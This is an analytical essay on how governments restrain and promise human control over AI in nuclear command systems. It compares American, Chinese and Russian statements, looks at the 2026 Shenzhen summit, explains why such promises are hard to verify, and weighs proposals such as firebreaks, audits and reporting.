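A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would give up his greatest power. Reluctance to do that is probably the strongest restraint, because it doesn't depend on a treaty or on any belief in arms control. It applies to the American president, who has sole authority to launch, and to the Chinese Communist Party, which insists on controlling the army. One Soviet missile engineer recalled that the head of the General Staff turned down a fully automatic launch system.

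Leaders' wish to stay in charge discourages them from automating the launch decision. Time pressure weakens this restraint mainly when a leader expects to be killed before he can give an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that case, and even then it apparently left the decision to three officers. But a president can keep the launch decision entirely to himself and still welcome software that sorts the warnings for him.

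Commanders' caution has been a weaker restraint. In March 2025, General Cotton said STRATCOM still had a gap to bridge before it could adopt AI. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). The quotation leaves unclear which data he meant, and STRATCOM handles plenty of data unrelated to missile warning. Still, Correll's statement suggests that officers who would never let AI choose a response have become comfortable with AI that interprets information.

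War would probably weaken their caution further. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

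Certification, the testing and approval of equipment for nuclear use, slows automation. It suits software that stays the same for years. If approval took two years and the maker issued a new version every six months, the approved version would be four versions out of date when it entered service. Officials could accept the old version, test updates less thoroughly, or not use the software at all, which is the easiest choice to defend for anything that handles a launch order.

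Certification does less to limit automation outside the formal boundary of NC3. A nuclear review board may never examine an intelligence analyst's summarising software, even if its output reaches the president. Governments can also loosen the rules in a crisis. The 2011 American instruction let a site commander halve the number of actions needed to release a missile report, and a government that expected an attack could waive software tests too.

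Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train models on real sensor data, and it keeps commercial tools off the most sensitive networks. But it also hides failures. If a civilian product drops important facts from its summaries, thousands of customers may notice. The few dozen users at a command post might take years to find the same fault, and outside researchers cannot look for it.

Fear of hacking is the restraint that should grow stronger in a crisis, when an opponent gains most from corrupting a warning. Kimball lists planted data and new openings for cyberattacks among the dangers of AI in nuclear operations. He adds that if the Pentagon joins its nuclear and conventional command systems, as it plans to, a wrong setting in software meant for conventional forces could lead to accidental nuclear use. Commanders have good reason to care, since a corrupted system would harm their own side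 first. But the same fear leads them to buy AI for cyber defence, so it affects which tasks they automate more than how many.

### What have the governments promised?

All three governments have said that people will control nuclear weapons, but in different words. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the main statements and finds a "broad but loose consensus". The Russian phrases in the table are unofficial machine translations.

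| Date | Statement | Key words | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions | Every critical step before and after the decision |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
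| 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| December 2024 | Russian comment to the UN | "human control over the operation of weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies" | The operation of weapons and equipment |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Weapons systems |
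| May 2026 | US report to the conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | "in all cases", a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing the president and carrying out his decision |
| 2026 | Russian report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |

The American report of May 2026 repeats most of the 2022 promise, which settles Saalman's doubt about whether the Trump administration still accepted it. However, it drops the words "all actions critical to", which may change the promise's meaning. The 2022 wording required a person at every critical step but let officials decide which steps were critical. The 2026 wording removes that loophole, but one person somewhere in the briefing process might satisfy it. Both versions also cover a decision to stop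 using nuclear weapons, which the Chinese and Russian phrases do not mention.

Section 1638 is the only one of these commitments in an act of Congress, and the Arms Control Association lists no later American law. It is also the narrowest, stating a policy that AI "should not compromise" human action in carrying out the president's orders. A missile crew that turns its keys by hand satisfies this policy even if software influenced the order.

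China's clearest nuclear commitment is Xi's statement with Biden. The white paper adds that people must take "the ultimate responsibility", but that passage is about weapons systems in general and does not cover the software that informs a leader.

Russia has been the most reluctant to accept common terms. In its 2024 comment, it called human control "an important constraint" but opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Its 2026 report describes the decisive role of human judgement as "an immutable constant", under strict oversight by the country's military and political leaders. The report does not say where in the process people must exercise this judgement, so the judgement could be Putin's or that of the officers in Perimeter's bunker.

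### A summary that leaves out a doubt

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. Suppose that 40 intelligence reports reach an American command post during a crisis. 39 of them suggest that an opponent is preparing its missiles for launch, and one notes that the activity resembles an exercise held every autumn. A language model condenses all 40 into half a page and leaves out the exercise. An officer reads the summary, sees nothing wrong and sends it on, and the president orders a strike.

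This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because the president made the decision, and with section 1638, because people carried out his order. China's and Russia's wording would allow the same thing in their own command posts. China's white paper would not apply, since a program that writes summaries is not a weapons system. The program might count as military equipment under Russia's 2024 comment, but an officer controlled it, and human judgement still played the decisive role promised in 2026.

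Only the American promises about informing the president cover the summary. The 2022 wording applies to choosing what to leave out only if that choice was an action critical to informing him. It plainly was, but nobody could have known that without reading the original reports. The 2022 wording would also allow the mistake if the officer's approval of the half page counts as keeping a human in the loop. The 2026 wording is even easier to satisfy, because a person did take part in informing the president.

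Checking the summary takes time. If the officer had read four of the 40 reports, chosen at random, he would have had a 10% chance of finding the doubt. For a 50% chance, he would have had to read 20. At a minute each, that would have taken 20 minutes, almost three times the seven that Blair's timeline leaves the president. If he had checked the summary weeks before a crisis, he would have had time to read all 40 reports.

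Shanahan has warned of this kind of error. In a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, he wrote that using AI to combine data from many sources "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders rely on. Even the broadest promise would protect a president from that false confidence only if it came with a procedure, such as requiring the software to list every report that conflicts with its summary or requiring a second officer to look for one.

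### Talks at the UN and the NPT conference

The UN General Assembly has asked for something close to such a procedure. Resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, urges nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over command systems that use AI. To operationalize that control, governments would have to work out how they will maintain it. The resolution also urges them to affirm that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It is not binding, though, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice.

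Earlier attempts at a shared text had mixed results. The State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI included the promise of human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Kimball points out that the published version omitted it. The United States endorsed almost the same sentence a year later at an international summit on military AI in Seoul, so it had not abandoned the idea. But Kimball says this series of summits lacks American, Russian and Chinese support, and its agenda is too broad to address nuclear weapons properly.

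The 2026 NPT review conference failed to agree on an outcome, like the two before it. According to Kimball, the five nuclear states that the treaty recognises insisted on removing every passage that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations, or even to urgent discussions. The American delegation said it had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball found the offer vague and feared that talks among five countries with such different forces would become an excuse for doing nothing.

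The disputes he describes were about disarmament and China's build-up, not AI. Washington and Moscow both restated their commitment to human control in their reports to the conference, so those promises stand despite its failure. But the five states missed the conference's chance to turn separate national statements into a joint one.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin had another chance when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Eight days earlier, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the three governments were negotiating an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear sphere. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* said that the rules under discussion would prevent automated decisions on nuclear use, and that Moscow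 was wary of formal limits that might restrict its freedom of action.

The leaders announced no such agreement. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. Three deal with UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, The Korea Times reported.

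The reports before the summit may still have been accurate, since officials could have discussed a text on AI and failed to agree on it. Alternatively, the sources could have exaggerated how far the talks had got.

Trump and Xi also met separately that day, but it is unclear what they agreed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described an understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. Under the first, people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and under the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is a much weaker commitment because it would let a machine choose to destroy a single radar, even one that warns of nuclear attack, as long as nobody considered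 this a major operation.

Neither version mentions nuclear weapons, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military use. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the 2024 statement with Biden, which also dealt specifically with nuclear weapons.

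The summit did leave some openings. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. A working crisis line would let a leader ask about an ambiguous warning, which a promise of human control does not. Washington and Beijing also have a separate dialogue in which they can notify each other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Officials expected Trump and Xi to meet again in Miami in December. The title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) indicates that the three-way talks on nuclear risks were still to come that month.

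### Why are these promises hard to check?

Satellites can verify some limits on nuclear forces fairly easily. Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear states freeze the number of strategic launchers they each have. He counts fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China (including empty silos), and about 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites can detect new silos and submarines, but not whether an officer checks a warning before passing it on.

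Even an inspector watching from inside the command post would learn little about whether officers check the software's assessments. If an officer approved the assessment in each of 500 exercises, the software might have been right every time, or he might have stopped checking it. To tell the difference, the inspector would need to see exercises in which the software was wrong, and a government would be reluctant to show a rival how its warning system fails.

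The inspector could learn more by reading the program, but a hostile one could also learn how to attack it. A partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a program and that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could record the fingerprint on one visit and compare it on the next without reading the program. A match would show that the copy they inspected was unchanged, but not that officers used that copy or that other bunkers held the same one. Engineers also have to update software for innocent reasons, especially if it learns from data, so a new fingerprint would not prove cheating.

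A government could also keep the promise in peacetime and drop it in a crisis. Inspectors would probably have left by then, and removing a person's role might take only a few minutes.

### What could governments do?

Kimball wants nuclear states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems, so that software cannot take a step leading to nuclear use without human approval. For example, algorithms that help with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Each government can do this without trusting its rivals, because the separation also protects it from its own mistakes. It would also add little delay in a system where people already relay the launch order.

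A gap of this kind would stop a program from launching missiles, but it would not stop bad information. In the case where the summary left out a doubt, the officer himself carried that summary across the gap. Perimeter might even meet a requirement for such a gap, since its builders say that three officers stand between its sensors and its command rockets.

Kimball's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets would apply earlier, to the software that shapes a president's options long before a crisis. It would also be harder to define, because planners have used computers for decades and governments would have to agree on which programs count as AI.

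He also proposes that nuclear states regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools their command systems use and what safeguards they have adopted. This could help because a Chinese planner who reads the American statement that AI is "integral" to STRATCOM's mission cannot tell whether it refers to missile warnings or maintenance records, and may assume the worst. A short public list of tasks for which STRATCOM does not use AI would narrow the possibilities. Rivals could not check the list, and governments would probably leave their most sensitive systems out of their reports, so reporting would reduce misunderstandings more than deliberate cheating.

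Audits could provide better evidence, at least to the government that carries them out. Auditors with security clearance, but from outside the command that uses the software, could hide a doubt in each of 200 sets of test reports and count how many summaries mention it. If all 200 did, they could be 95% confident that the software leaves out such doubts less than about 1.5% of the time:

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

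The 3 comes from a standard statistical rule for tests that find no failures. The result would apply only to doubts like the ones in the test, and the auditors would have to repeat the work after every update. A rival would have little reason to believe a perfect score, but the government would learn whether to trust its own software.

Talks on definitions would be even easier. Russia's complaint that "meaningful human control" has no clear meaning is a reason to discuss what it should mean. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. Diplomats could go through invented cases, such as the summary that left out a doubt, and say whether their governments would consider each one a breach, without revealing anything about real systems. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to do this.

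The remaining proposal is to change alert posture. Kimball wants governments to move away from prompt retaliation. This would give leaders more time than software could and, unlike the other measures, would remove one of the main reasons to automate. It is also the hardest measure to achieve, because armed forces would have to give up an option they value, and a rival could not easily verify that they had.

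The Pentagon may be considering a smaller change. It is reviewing nuclear strategy instead of conducting a formal posture review. According to an NBC News report relayed by the Arms Control Association, Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", which calls for a massive strike on an opponent's nuclear forces. This could ease Chinese and Russian fears of being disarmed. But he also wants more options for using nuclear weapons in a regional war. Planners who had to adjust those options during a fast-moving battle would have a new reason to want AI.

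### Are the promises worth anything?

Sceptics argue that the governments have promised only what they already wanted, since no leader would choose to give up control of nuclear weapons. The promises are worded loosely enough to allow the systems that each country is known to have, and they state no penalty for breaking them. A government can also withdraw a policy quickly, as Trump did with Biden's main executive order on AI. Kimball supports the principle of human control but considers "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate without new laws and international agreements.

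The Trump administration nevertheless repeated the American nuclear promise while abandoning much of Biden's approach to AI, which suggests that support for the promise extends beyond one party. A government that has publicly ruled out an automated launch system has also made it harder to bluff with one. That would be a disadvantage if automated threats make opponents back down, as Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys tentatively suggest.

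Promises to keep a human in control do little to reassure a rival that is worried about speed. Some Chinese researchers fear that an American president might decide in 90 seconds, and such a decision would still be under human control.

Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are probably more useful inside the government that makes them than outside it. An official who opposes a risky project can cite the commitment, and a supporter of the project has to explain why the automated step is not critical. These arguments happen years before a crisis, when engineers are still deciding whether to connect warning software to launch equipment. If the connection is never built, a president with a few minutes left could not use it, though he might be willing to ignore the policy.
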